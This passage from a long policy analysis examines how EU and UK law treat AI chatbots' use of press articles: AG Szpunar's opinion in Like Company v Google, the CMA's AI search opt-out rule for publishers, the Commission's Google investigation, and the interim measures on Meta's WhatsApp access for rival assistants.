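Google welcomed this part of the opinion. AFP's *IA* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that Szpunar recognises that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. That is broadly accurate but omits the conditions. The opinion is also weaker support for Google than the quote suggests, because Szpunar wrote that some of his views on the hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in future cases. If the Court follows his advice, its judgment will not deal with training. It may soon have another chance to do so, because Hungarian courts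 have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*.

### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs what people do on its own territory. Suppose a developer's crawler copies a Hungarian article to a data centre in Oregon, where the developer trains its model. Because the copies are in the United States, it isn't obvious that a European publisher can object to them under European law, or that its opt-out has legal force there. If European law does not apply, a developer could train elsewhere to avoid Europe's rules and still sell the model in Europe. If it does apply, European rightholders would have a say over training anywhere in the world.

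Szpunar asks whether European law governs the training before he asks whether training involves copying, because the conditions of the European exception matter only if that law applies. But this discussion is in the part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical. The answers he proposes to the Court don't depend on where Google trained Gemini, so the judgment could easily leave the question unresolved.

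He also considers the trained model separately from its training, which could matter a great deal when the training happens abroad. If the model contained a copy of a work, storing it on a European server would mean making or keeping a copy in Europe, wherever the training took place. If it contained no copy, a rightholder would have to object to the training itself, under the law of the place where it happened. Courts in other cases have had to decide whether a model contains a copy, and that question is still one of the main reasons a company's choice of location could affect its liability.

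Territoriality is a much smaller problem for a chatbot's answers than for its training. Szpunar concludes that Article 15 can govern the Hungarian dispute without breaching the principle of territoriality, and his proposed test concerns whether the chatbot makes an article available in the relevant EU territory. A developer that moves its training to another continent still provides answers in the EU when it serves people in Budapest.

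### When an answer infringes

Szpunar assumes that Gemini used Like Company's articles to answer questions, and he treats grounding as an online use of a press publication. In grounding, unlike in training, an online service fetches a particular article from the web because a user has asked about its subject, and bases its answer on that article. This is quite similar to what search engines and news aggregators do, and legislators wrote the right with those services in mind.

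Online use is not enough for infringement, however. Szpunar proposes that grounding can infringe the right in either of two ways.

Whether grounding infringes can depend on how the system got the article. Grounding can involve making technical copies, and these infringe if the chatbot bypassed effective measures that restrict access to the article or prevent its extraction, such as a paywall. Developers and publishers will probably argue about whether an instruction in robots.txt counts as an effective measure, because a crawler can ignore it.

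The other depends on the chatbot's answer. The provider infringes the reproduction right if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. If answers to related questions do this systematically, the provider also infringes the right of making available to the public. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, paraphrasing does not in itself exempt an answer from the law. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, he takes the same view of the fact that a model generates text by prediction.

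Publishers cannot charge for an answer that reports only the facts from a lawfully accessed article. The reason, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, is that the right protects the investment in producing a publication and does not give publishers a monopoly over the news. Without this rule, the first newspaper to report an event could stop others from reporting it.

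It also means that the proposed right addresses only part of the publishers' complaint, which is that AI summaries replace their articles and take away their readers. A neutral summary can do that as well as a close copy can, but Szpunar's test covers only the copy.

Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open on the web implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this, partly because the measures that block a chatbot's crawler can also affect how a site appears in search results. Leaving a site open to search engines therefore does not imply consent to other uses.

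He would hold the provider responsible, and not just the user who typed the question, if infringing uses are inherent in the provider's business model or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition would give every chatbot company in Europe a reason to filter its answers and respect publishers' blocks. Google's filter on Bard in France was such a measure, though an imperfect one.

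Like Company's own example probably fails the test. The dolphin article was free to read, so Gemini had no paywall to bypass. Gemini's inaccuracy helped Google's case, because an answer that is mostly invented can hardly be a recognisable copy. Szpunar also thinks that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. A publisher has good reason to be annoyed when a chatbot attributes a pool it invented to the publisher's reporting, but the press publishers' right isn't designed to deal with false summaries.

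### One article, three summaries

In the earlier example, a French regional newspaper reports that the local maternity ward will close on 1 March. Suppose the article is free to read and opens in a corridor where midwives used to hang a leaf on a paper tree for every newborn, but where nobody has added one since Christmas. It then says that the ward has been open for 61 years, that the hospital can't find enough anaesthetists, and that the nearest other ward is 48 kilometres away. It ends with a midwife who plans to take the tree home.

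A resident asks a chatbot about the closure. In the first version, it answers that the ward closes on 1 March because of a shortage of anaesthetists, and that the next nearest ward is 48 kilometres away. These are facts, so the answer is very likely lawful. The newspaper gets nothing for it, even if a reporter spent a month getting the hospital to confirm the story.

In the second version, the chatbot writes four plain paragraphs that cover every fact in the article, arranged by topic, with none of the scenes. The resident has no reason to open the article. This is probably lawful too, because it uses the article's information but not its form of expression. It is the least certain of the three, though, because the newspaper could argue that its choice of details is part of how it told the story. The Court would then have to decide how much of a paraphrase must be recognisable.

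In the third version, the chatbot changes a word here and there, but it starts with the corridor and the missing leaves, moves on to the 61 years and the anaesthetists, and ends with the midwife taking the tree home. This probably infringes the reproduction right, even if no complete sentence matches. If the chatbot regularly answers questions about the newspaper's stories this way, its provider probably also infringes the right of making available.

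If the article was behind a paywall and the chatbot's crawler got around it, even the first version would involve an infringement, because the system made an unlawful copy to produce a harmless answer. The newspaper might never find out, since it would see only two sentences of facts that the chatbot could have got from another site.

### Can publishers refuse?

Szpunar believes his interpretation balances the interests of publishers and chatbot providers fairly, partly because it "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers" (point 235). Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately, and publishers can block chatbots by technical means or sue if the answers are too close to the articles. So publishers should be able to sell access.

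Schrepel, who writes about competition law, argues that no competition authority has found that publishers have this power. Since 2020, five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google, including the French Autorité, the UK's CMA and the European Commission, and Szpunar cites none of them. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. He concedes that many of these claims are standard and that a missing citation doesn't make a claim wrong.

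Schrepel's main objection concerns each side's outside option, meaning what it can do if it walks away. A newspaper that blocks Google's crawler may drop out of Google Search, its main source of readers, while a chatbot provider that loses access to one newspaper can use another. Schrepel points out that Szpunar relied on this crawler problem at point 227 to reject Google's argument about implied consent, yet eight points later treated the ability to block as a source of strength for publishers.

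This criticism is persuasive as far as Google is concerned. The Court found in May that publishers were in the weaker position when negotiating a price with online services. In his 2025 opinion on the Italian scheme, Szpunar had also described a market with a strong imbalance between platforms and publishers, according to a press release from the Court. The markets for search and chatbots arguably differ, since newspapers depend on search engines for readers while chatbots depend on newspapers for facts, but Google runs both services and collects pages for both with the same crawler.

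The objection is weaker for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, because publishers lose little by blocking its crawlers. Even Google has offered some separation between search and AI use since it launched Google-Extended, although that came more than three months into the period covered by Like Company's claim.

Schrepel's point that providers can easily replace a publisher applies to all of these companies, and it is stronger because the law does not protect facts. If a newspaper blocks every chatbot, other sites will repeat the main facts of its stories, and a chatbot can lawfully summarise those sites. Only publishers that have material nobody else can match, or that negotiate together, seem likely to have the strength Szpunar describes.

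This undermines his confidence that the right, as he interprets it, is enough to produce a fair balance, but it doesn't show that he has misread Article 15. The directive protects press publications whether or not their publishers are good at bargaining, and a weak bargaining position wouldn't be a reason to give publishers ownership of facts. If publishers can't refuse in practice, they would also need competition law, as in France, or a scheme like Italy's, which the Court has now accepted on conditions.

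### The case against deciding too much

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics that takes no stakeholder funding, warned the Court about the Hungarian reference before Szpunar wrote his opinion. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, published in March, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that the publisher's complaint was plausible but thought the reference was poorly suited to a landmark ruling. In their view, the Hungarian court had confused chatbots, language models and search engines, and had mixed up training with display and the press publishers' right with authors' copyright.

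Szpunar met many of these objections. He separated training from answers, advised the Court to leave training aside, and considered the two questions about answers together, as the society had suggested. He also insisted that the case is about the press publishers' right.

But Szpunar went further than the European Copyright Society, which had urged the Court to avoid drawing broad conclusions from an uncertain factual record. Quintais, who helped draft the society's comment, notes that it didn't propose anything like Szpunar's test of whether an article's expression is systematically recognisable in a chatbot's answers. Szpunar built a general framework for chatbots on a case whose only detailed example is an answer that probably doesn't infringe, then added a long discussion of training in case the Court wanted it. He justifies this by saying that an Advocate General's role is to assist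 the Court. National courts do need guidance, since two more Hungarian references are pending and chatbots are already in daily use, but nobody has tried his test on an infringing answer, and it may need revising when someone does.

The society also feared that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which large, mostly non-European companies pay for content and sell AI as a service, while creators still lack a say or a fair share of the money. Szpunar's approach largely avoids this for training, because developers generally wouldn't need a licence unless rightholders had opted out. Some of the effect could still appear in grounding. A small European developer could avoid licensing costs by reporting only facts from articles it had accessed lawfully, but a large company could afford to license whole archives and offer richer answers.

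### The judgment still to come

The Court had not given judgment by early December 2026. *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, an entry in the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the case as under deliberation. AFP expects a ruling within about six months of the opinion, or by May 2027. The judges can reject Szpunar's advice, but they follow their Advocates General more often than not.

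Whatever the Court of Justice decides, the Budapest court will then have to determine whether Like Company is a press publisher under the directive and whether Gemini's answers reproduced its articles. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test, the company will need a stronger example than the one about dolphins.

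## Google's AI search features before the UK and EU competition authorities

Whether publishers can refuse to supply Google's AI depends on what they would lose by refusing, which is a matter for competition authorities more than for copyright courts. The UK's CMA has gone furthest, ordering Google on 3 June 2026 to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI products while staying in ordinary search results. This was the first conduct requirement the CMA had imposed on any company. The European Commission has been investigating much the same conduct as a possible abuse of dominance since 9 December 2025, but had not announced formal charges by early December 2026.

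### How the CMA came to write the rule

According to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, the CMA opened its investigation on 14 January 2025 and designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October, three days before the statutory deadline. It proposed the publisher rule on 28 January 2026 and held online roundtables in February. The process took less than 17 months from the start of the investigation to the final text.

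Designation alone did not change how Google had to treat publishers, and the 2024 Act limits what the CMA can include in a conduct requirement.

Each requirement has to serve at least one of the Act's three objectives. Fair dealing means users, including businesses such as publishers, are treated fairly and on reasonable terms. Open choices means users can choose freely and easily between the company's services and those of others. Trust and transparency means users have the information they need to decide whether and how to deal with the company. The publisher rule is meant to serve both fair dealing and trust and transparency.

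The requirement must also be of a type on an exhaustive list in the Act. For the opt-out, the CMA used the type that stops a company from requiring or incentivising people to use its other products alongside the designated one. On this view, Google's generative AI was a separate product that publishers had to supply if they wanted to appear in Search. France's Autorité de la concurrence made a similar objection to Bard, but had to base it on a promise from Google. The other two types that the CMA used cover giving users clear information and presenting options so that users can decide in their own interests.

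Finally, the requirement has to be proportionate. The CMA must state its aim, judge whether the rule would achieve it, check whether a less burdensome rule would work equally well, and make sure the disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim. The CMA thought the benefits of the publisher rule, largely from supporting the production of good web content, were hard to quantify but potentially very large. Google said the CMA had overestimated them. Google had announced in March that it was already developing a specific opt-out for AI features in Search, and the CMA took this as a sign that the controls would not be very onerous.

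### What publishers can withhold

The rule protects anyone who puts content on the web, not only newspapers, and applies to whatever Google collects through the crawlers that serve its search engine. Skyscanner, Trainline and Yelp responded to the consultation.

Publishers get two controls. Google-Extended, which Google launched after the Bard investigation began, must cover training and fine-tuning for all of Google's generative AI, as well as grounding outside Search, for example in Gemini. A newer control must cover grounding in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. It must work for individual directories and pages as well as whole sites, so a newspaper could leave its sports results in AI Overviews and withhold only the articles that took its reporters a month.

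Google objected to page-level control, arguing that it would have to keep re-crawling sites, that users would get a fragmented service, and that withdrawing single pages would not fix systematic problems with accuracy. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association replied that a tag on the page would be enough, much like the tags Google already recognises for other purposes. The CMA sided with the publishers. It had seen no evidence that the control would require more crawling, and it thought sites with mixed content would be more likely to use an opt-out if they didn't have to withdraw everything.

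The CMA also changed its mind about fine-tuning. Its January proposal would not have let publishers withhold content from training for the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, and publishers objected. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with publishers' loss of traffic, and that an opt-out could worsen its ranking of pages because it also used these models to judge their relevance. The final rule covers all training. Google then told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build an additional control, which suggests the burden was never very heavy.

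Many publishers asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding, but the CMA refused. Google argued that such controls would let publishers free-ride, by staying in the answers to get traffic while refusing the training that makes the answers possible. The CMA instead feared that more controls inside Search would be confusing, and it saw no evidence that they were needed outside Search. A publisher that wants Gemini to draw on its current articles therefore still has to let Google train on them.

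Another gap concerns datasets that others have compiled. Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, which explain how the authority reads its rule, Google may not knowingly pay a third party to crawl a site that has opted out. But it may still take that site's articles from an open-source dataset if the articles were obtained legally. Publishers objected that the legality of some of these datasets is unclear or contested. The CMA replied that such datasets are open to everyone, so Google's power in search gives it no advantage in using them. That is a fair answer for a competition authority, but it will disappoint publishers who thought they had opted out of training.

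Google must not punish publishers for using the controls, for example by ranking them lower or by removing the snippets from their listings, as its old setting did. The CMA accepts that opting out may have indirect effects on ranking that Google cannot fully control. Google is allowed to advertise the benefits of staying in and to negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls. It could therefore pay publishers not to opt out, as many of them hope it will.

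### Whether publishers will dare to use it

Some respondents told the CMA that publishers might feel unable to opt out even with good controls, because AI Overviews are so prominent and people increasingly rely on them. If ten local newspapers cover the closure of a maternity ward and one opts out, Google can still write its summary from the other nine and link to them. The tenth keeps its ordinary listing further down the page but loses its chance of a link in the summary, and its opt-out does little to hurt Google.

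For this reason some publishers wanted the CMA to move on to fair terms, including payment. The CMA still thinks the opt-out will improve their bargaining position, and it has promised to monitor whether they secure fair payment. It will bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed, but it did not give a date or say how it would decide whether the work is needed.

In its *Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the CMA's January proposals to do little to help new search engines and to change market shares at most marginally. Partly for that reason, it considered the publisher rule important, since publishers would still depend on Google and need some protection from the effects.

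### Information for publishers and credit for sources

An opt-out is of limited use to a publisher that doesn't know what it gains by staying in. Google therefore has to tell each publisher how often AI features in Search displayed its content, how many people clicked through to its site, and the click-through rate. It has to keep these figures separate from those for ordinary search results.

Many publishers also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because people use the two differently. Google said that users increasingly move between them in one session and that figures for each feature would fluctuate too much to be useful. The CMA let Google combine the figures but required it to mark visits that come from AI features, so that publishers can check in their own analytics whether those readers stay on the site or leave at once. The CMA reasonably thought that publishers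 would trust their own measurements more than Google's.

The January proposal called for "sufficient" credit to sources. Many respondents found this vague and wanted "prominent" credit or a minimum standard. Google said that it already had every reason to credit its sources, and that a stricter rule requiring it to identify every source that contributed significantly to an answer could force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links.

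The final text requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. But Google may consider the user's experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity". A small icon that expands into a list of links could well comply, though reasonable people could disagree about whether it should. The CMA accepted this because it did not want to dictate the design of a product that changes every few months.

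### What the CMA dropped or refused

The CMA's draft notes had referred to factuality metrics, which measure how accurate Google's AI answers are. Google argued that publishers could not act on the metrics, that bad actors could use them to game its systems, and that rivals would learn competitively sensitive details.

In paragraph 3.51 of its decision, the CMA gave three reasons for removing the metrics. Generative AI is probabilistic and cannot always be accurate. If only Google had to publish figures, nobody could compare them with those of other services, which might put Google at a competitive disadvantage. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services.

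The first and last of these reasons are weak. If a system makes mistakes, that is a reason to publish its error rate, and evidence about relative accuracy is scarce partly because developers don't have to publish any. The worry about comparison is stronger. If Google announced that 92% of its answers were accurate and no competitor published anything, users might switch to a worse service. But that is an argument for requiring every large developer to report accuracy in the same way, which the CMA cannot do with a rule addressed to one company.

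Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factuality, and the CMA expects the explanation to cover how Google deals with inaccuracies. The public will get a description of Google's methods but not the results. Google must also tell the CMA what it leaves out of the explanation, so the CMA can learn a good deal about how Google measures accuracy, and it could use its formal powers to ask for the results.

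The CMA also refused to require a special complaints process for publishers whose work Google's AI misattributes, because it feared that Google would have to act on complaints from a material fraction of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers and to the option of withdrawing the affected pages, but admitted that publishers cannot see the data the buttons collect. This is a weak remedy for a newspaper that wants Google to correct an error, since withdrawal also removes the newspaper from correct answers.

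Two weeks later the CMA was more generous to publishers in its fair ranking requirement, which Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, a law firm's overview, dates to 17 June. Under the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, Google must have processes for feedback from publishers. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about a material change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA. A similar threshold would have helped with the problem of volume for AI answers too.

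The most important refusal concerned many publishers' request that Google use one crawler for search and another for AI, so that they could block only the AI crawler. They said this would be simpler, give them better data, and let them trust that Google was respecting their wishes. The Association of Online Publishers noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers.

Google called the idea of separate crawlers an extreme structural remedy that would cause major disruption. Microsoft, which has its own search engine, also thought it would be disproportionate. The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, but that separate crawlers would cost much more, so the proportionality test favoured better controls. Google would have to crawl most of the web twice, and the small extra load on each website would add up across billions of them.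 Publishers had pointed out that Google already operates several crawlers. The CMA replied that these work on a much smaller scale, citing May 2025 figures in which Googlebot made up about 50% of all web crawling and Google's image crawler 3.3%.

The CMA is probably right that a second crawler would not settle whether publishers can trust Google. Google could still pass pages from its search crawler to its AI systems, and publishers could not detect this from their server logs. Someone would have to inspect Google's systems with or without a second crawler. When French investigators tested TF1's opt-out, their only evidence was Bard's answers, and a second crawler would have added little. The better argument for a separate crawler is that publishers could block Google's AI with the tools they already use to block OpenAI's.

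### Deadlines, reports and the audit that Google avoided

Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. Google has three more months, until 3 March 2027, to introduce the control for individual pages. Some publishers thought six months was too long because Google could build on systems it already had. The CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), reported that Google was already rolling out parts of the control and some of the new information. The rule lasts until 10 October 2030, when Google's designation ends, unless the CMA changes or revokes the rule earlier. The CMA can apply the rule again if it renews the designation.

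The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* (2026) requires Google to report on its own compliance. The first report, covering the period up to 3 December 2026, is due on 3 January 2027, and the second is due on 3 July 2027. After that, reports are annual. They must contain enough data and internal documents for the CMA to verify what Google says, including the number of publishers that use each control and the steps Google has taken to make sure the controls work, such as adversarial testing. A named officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary.

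One item on the list requires Google to describe any new generative AI services and features it has "developed or released" during the period and to explain how the controls apply to them. Read literally, this would give a competition authority regular information about some products before the public sees them, but only as far as the authority needs it to protect publishers.

Several respondents also wanted an independent audit at the start, to give publishers confidence and set a baseline for later checks. Google said that a third-party audit would be inefficient and disproportionate and that its internal processes should be enough. The CMA decided that it did not need an independent baseline report because it would have Google's implementation plan and periodic reports, but it kept the option of commissioning an expert report if it has concerns.

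The French experience suggests that the CMA's approach is risky, since Google withheld evidence for months even from an independent trustee. An outside auditor is no guarantee either, because the Autorité had to overrule that trustee on Bard. The CMA's approach depends on its own staff reading the reports sceptically and asking for more.

### Foreign publishers, British users

The January draft defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available to people in the UK through Google's search engine. Google worried that this wording might also cover its use of a foreign publisher's articles in answers to users abroad. The final text covers publishers wherever they are based, but only for AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK. The CMA's notes allow Google to rely on the location a person's device reports.

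A French regional newspaper could use the British rule to keep its article out of an AI Overview shown to someone in Leeds, but not out of one shown to someone in Lyon. The CMA reasoned that if only British publishers could opt out, they might lose readers to foreign rivals that had to stay in. Google already tracks where its users are, so limiting the rule to answers shown in the UK is fairly easy.

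The UK limit is harder to apply to training, because the same model may answer users in many countries. Google-Extended already operates worldwide, so an opt-out from training outside Search applies in every country. For the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, the CMA acknowledged that restricting the control to the UK might add some cost and noted that Google could choose to comply more broadly.

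The ban on retaliation, by contrast, is not limited to British answers. The CMA added it because some publishers might fear that if they opted out in the UK, Google would rank them lower in other countries.

Google announced its new opt-out on the day of the CMA's decision and said it would be available worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) and other news reports. The offer was voluntary outside the UK, but it gave the European Commission a specific measure to examine.

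### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission's case AT.40983 covers Google's use of web publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also covers YouTube videos, which Google can use for AI training without paying their uploaders.

The Commission's first suspicion is that Google imposes unfair terms. It is looking at whether Google uses publishers' and creators' content without appropriate payment and without giving them a real chance to refuse. A publisher that refuses may lose its place in Search, and a creator cannot upload to YouTube without agreeing to this use. Article 102 lists unfair trading conditions as an example of abuse, so the theory has a clear legal basis.

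The appropriate payment is harder to determine. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar, EU law will let Google train on articles unless publishers opt out, and will let it report the facts in them without paying. Google could then argue that it took for free only what anyone may take for free. The publishers' best reply is that the law gave them an opt-out and Google made it too damaging to use.

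The Commission's other theory is that Google may be distorting competition between AI models by giving itself privileged access to content. Other developers have no search engine that makes publishers give them access to content, and YouTube bars them from training on its videos. To win on this point, the Commission would have to show that this difference in access can harm competition. Google will presumably answer that OpenAI and Anthropic have built excellent models without it.

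These two theories could lead to quite different remedies. Letting creators refuse, or paying them, would address unfair terms. A remedy for rivals might instead open YouTube's videos to every developer, which creators who object to one company training on their work would like even less. An effective right to refuse Google would partly address both concerns, because it would put Google in roughly the same position as its competitors.

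The investigation has made slow public progress. The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint in February 2026. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's AI search opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. According to *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (The Express Tribune, 2026), a Reuters report, the Commission asked whether publishers would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about changes to Google's search box that bring AI Overviews and AI Mode together. If AI answers become the main part of the results page, opting out will hurt publishers more, however well the control works. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough.

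In October, five French publisher groups complained to the Commission about AI Overviews, with evidence from the feature's launch in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). One of them was SEPM, a complainant in the original French case. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities in the EU can no longer apply Article 102 to the same practices. That may be one reason APIG's complaint in France relied on Google's 2022 commitments.

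The Commission's usual next step would be a statement of objections, which sets out formal charges and lets the company respond. The Commission has no legal deadline for sending one. It could also accept the opt-out as a binding commitment and close the case without finding an infringement, which would give the EU something close to the British control. Whether the commitment also included the information and reporting duties would depend on the negotiations.

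### Punishing the past or regulating the future

The Commission can use an Article 102 case to punish past conduct, which the CMA's rule cannot do. Google collected publishers' pages for AI for years before June 2026, and the British rule doesn't cover that period. It also doesn't require Google to remove opted-out articles from models that already contain them. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can fine Google for that conduct, and publishers can rely on the decision when they sue for damages in national courts.

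The Commission could also put search and YouTube in one case, because Article 102 is not limited to a designated activity. The CMA has designated Google in general search, so its rule covers what Google's search crawlers collect but not the videos that people upload directly to YouTube. The Commission does not have to choose its remedy from a list of permitted types, although the remedy must be proportionate. It could in principle order Google to use separate crawlers, which the CMA rejected, or to negotiate payment, as the Autorité required.

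The CMA could act faster because it did not have to prove abuse. In an Article 102 case, the company can contest that proof in court for years. The Commission opened its case on Google's comparison-shopping service in 2010 and fined Google in 2017, but the Court of Justice did not uphold the fine until 2024. On a similar schedule, the AI search case would end in about 2040, and AI Overviews will have changed substantially by then.

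A rule written in advance can also be more detailed and change with the product. The CMA could specify control by page, labelled clicks and regular reports, and it requires the controls to evolve as Google's AI does. It can also add rules. In September 2026 it published a revised plan for a choice screen on Android and Chrome, which would offer users alternatives to Google Search. According to *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen* (Rijo, 2026), the plan would include AI assistants and require clear attribution of publishers' sources. If assistants must provide that attribution to get a slot, some of the duty would extend to companies the CMA has never designated. On 26 October the CMA published the responses to its consultation on the plan, and it was still analysing them.

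The CMA's detailed rules cover only the products and companies it has thought of. By June 2026, according to the CMA, it had launched four strategic market status investigations into Google, Apple and Microsoft, but none into OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The EU's Digital Markets Act also sets rules in advance, but it has not yet helped publishers with AI summaries. The Commission fined Google €460 million for breaches in Search that began in March 2024, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), but the finding did not cover AI Overviews.

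Interim measures let a competition authority act before an ordinary case ends, with some of the speed of a rule. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their place in search. The order also requires non-discrimination and "value-based terms" for news publishers. It goes further than the British rule on value, a question the CMA has put off. The Commission has the same kind of power, but it would have to show a likely infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Google's worldwide opt-out makes that harder to show than it was when the case began.

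## WhatsApp and Android: EU rules on access for rival AI assistants

On 9 June 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta, which it has not done to Google over AI search. Meta must give rival AI assistants such as ChatGPT free access to WhatsApp while the Commission investigates whether it abused its dominance by shutting them out. Five weeks later the Commission specified, under the Digital Markets Act, how Google must open Android to rival assistants and share search data with competitors, including chatbot companies. These cases hardly involve publishers. The complaint is that one AI developer controls something that other AI developers need, so the law restricts some frontier developers to the benefit of others.

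### How Meta shut other assistants out of WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. A travel agent, for example, can use it to chat with customers. AI companies also used it to let people message ChatGPT, Perplexity or Luzia, a smaller Spanish assistant, without leaving WhatsApp.

Meta also built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (a different body from AGCOM, the communications regulator), opened a case about this in July 2025. In *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a post on a competition law blog, escadas explains that the AGCM was concerned that, because WhatsApp users got Meta AI without asking for it, Meta could bring an enormous customer base into a new market without having to win it there.

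On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the interface's terms to ban companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant. Businesses that used AI only incidentally, for example to answer customers' questions, could continue using the interface. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. The AGCM added the ban to its case in November and imposed interim measures in December. The Commission opened its own investigation, case AT.41034, on 4 December. Its objections of 9 February 2026 covered the European Economic Area except Italy, where, according to PPC Land, the AGCM's measures already applied.

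Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later it let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban. It sent Meta further objections on 15 April and extended its case to Italy. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, later said that competitors could not sustain so high a fee (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

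The June order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, under which access was free. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

### Why the Commission could act early

Interim measures require an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, and both were open to dispute.

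The European Commission found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and was probably abusing that position. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the abuse as refusing access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. That earlier access helped the Commission because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. If a dominant company has never shared something, competitors can usually demand it only if they can't compete without it. escadas relies on the Court of Justice's *Android Auto* judgment, on Google's software for cars, to argue that Meta can't refuse rivals a platform it built for outside companies to use.

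The urgency is more debatable. The Commission's theory is that assistants which gain users also gain data and experience, so a market that tips towards Meta AI might not tip back. Meta argued that its rivals didn't need WhatsApp, which seems fairly convincing for ChatGPT, given how popular its own app is, but less so for Luzia. The Commission rejected this argument, and its case doesn't depend on OpenAI being in danger, because it has to prevent harm to competition in the market as a whole. However, the Commission will need full proof when the investigation ends. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable for competing assistants or merely attractive. Indispensability is a harder standard for the Commission to meet than the one *Android Auto* suggests.

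This was only the second time the Commission had imposed interim measures under Regulation 1/2003, which has governed procedure in EU competition cases since 2004. The first was in 2019, when it told the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six major customers. Broadcom settled about a year later. Interim measures are rare partly because, to meet the test, the Commission has to collect a good deal of evidence about a market and then defend a prediction about it in court. An earlier attempt under the previous rules had also failed. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, but the EU courts suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

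Meta could hope for something similar. It announced on the day of the order that it would appeal, and it had about ten weeks to do so. By early December 2026, public reports had not confirmed that it had filed, and there was no sign that the General Court, which hears such cases first, had suspended the order. An appeal alone does not suspend the order. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the decision still provides for free access for up to three years.

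The Commission relied on Article 102 although WhatsApp is also subject to the Digital Markets Act. Steptoe points out that none of the duties listed in the Act fitted the case. The Act's messaging rule requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, and an AI assistant is not one. Article 102 is more open-ended, so the Commission could apply it to a product that the Act's drafters did not have in mind.

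### Whom the order helps

Meta's main public objection was that "some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press). Meta named OpenAI and said European companies that pay for WhatsApp Business would be subsidising it.

Meta is right that the order helps OpenAI. Ribera said that half of the complainants were American AI companies and that the rules "do not care about nationality". But the Commission restored the price Meta itself had chosen, as is natural in a temporary order. It objected to a fee that kept all rival assistants out, and its final decision could still allow a fee. If AI assistants do cost Meta more to serve than a hotel's booking line, a fee that covered the extra cost would be hard to call an abuse.

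Meta is now under something like a television must-carry rule for AI assistants, except that its duty depends on its dominance and expires when the case ends. The order also doesn't require Meta to give rivals any prominence. Meta AI appears throughout the app, while users have to seek out ChatGPT. The measures the AGCM proposed in November 2025 went somewhat further, because they would also have barred changes that gave Meta AI more presence in WhatsApp at competitors' expense.

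### Opening Android

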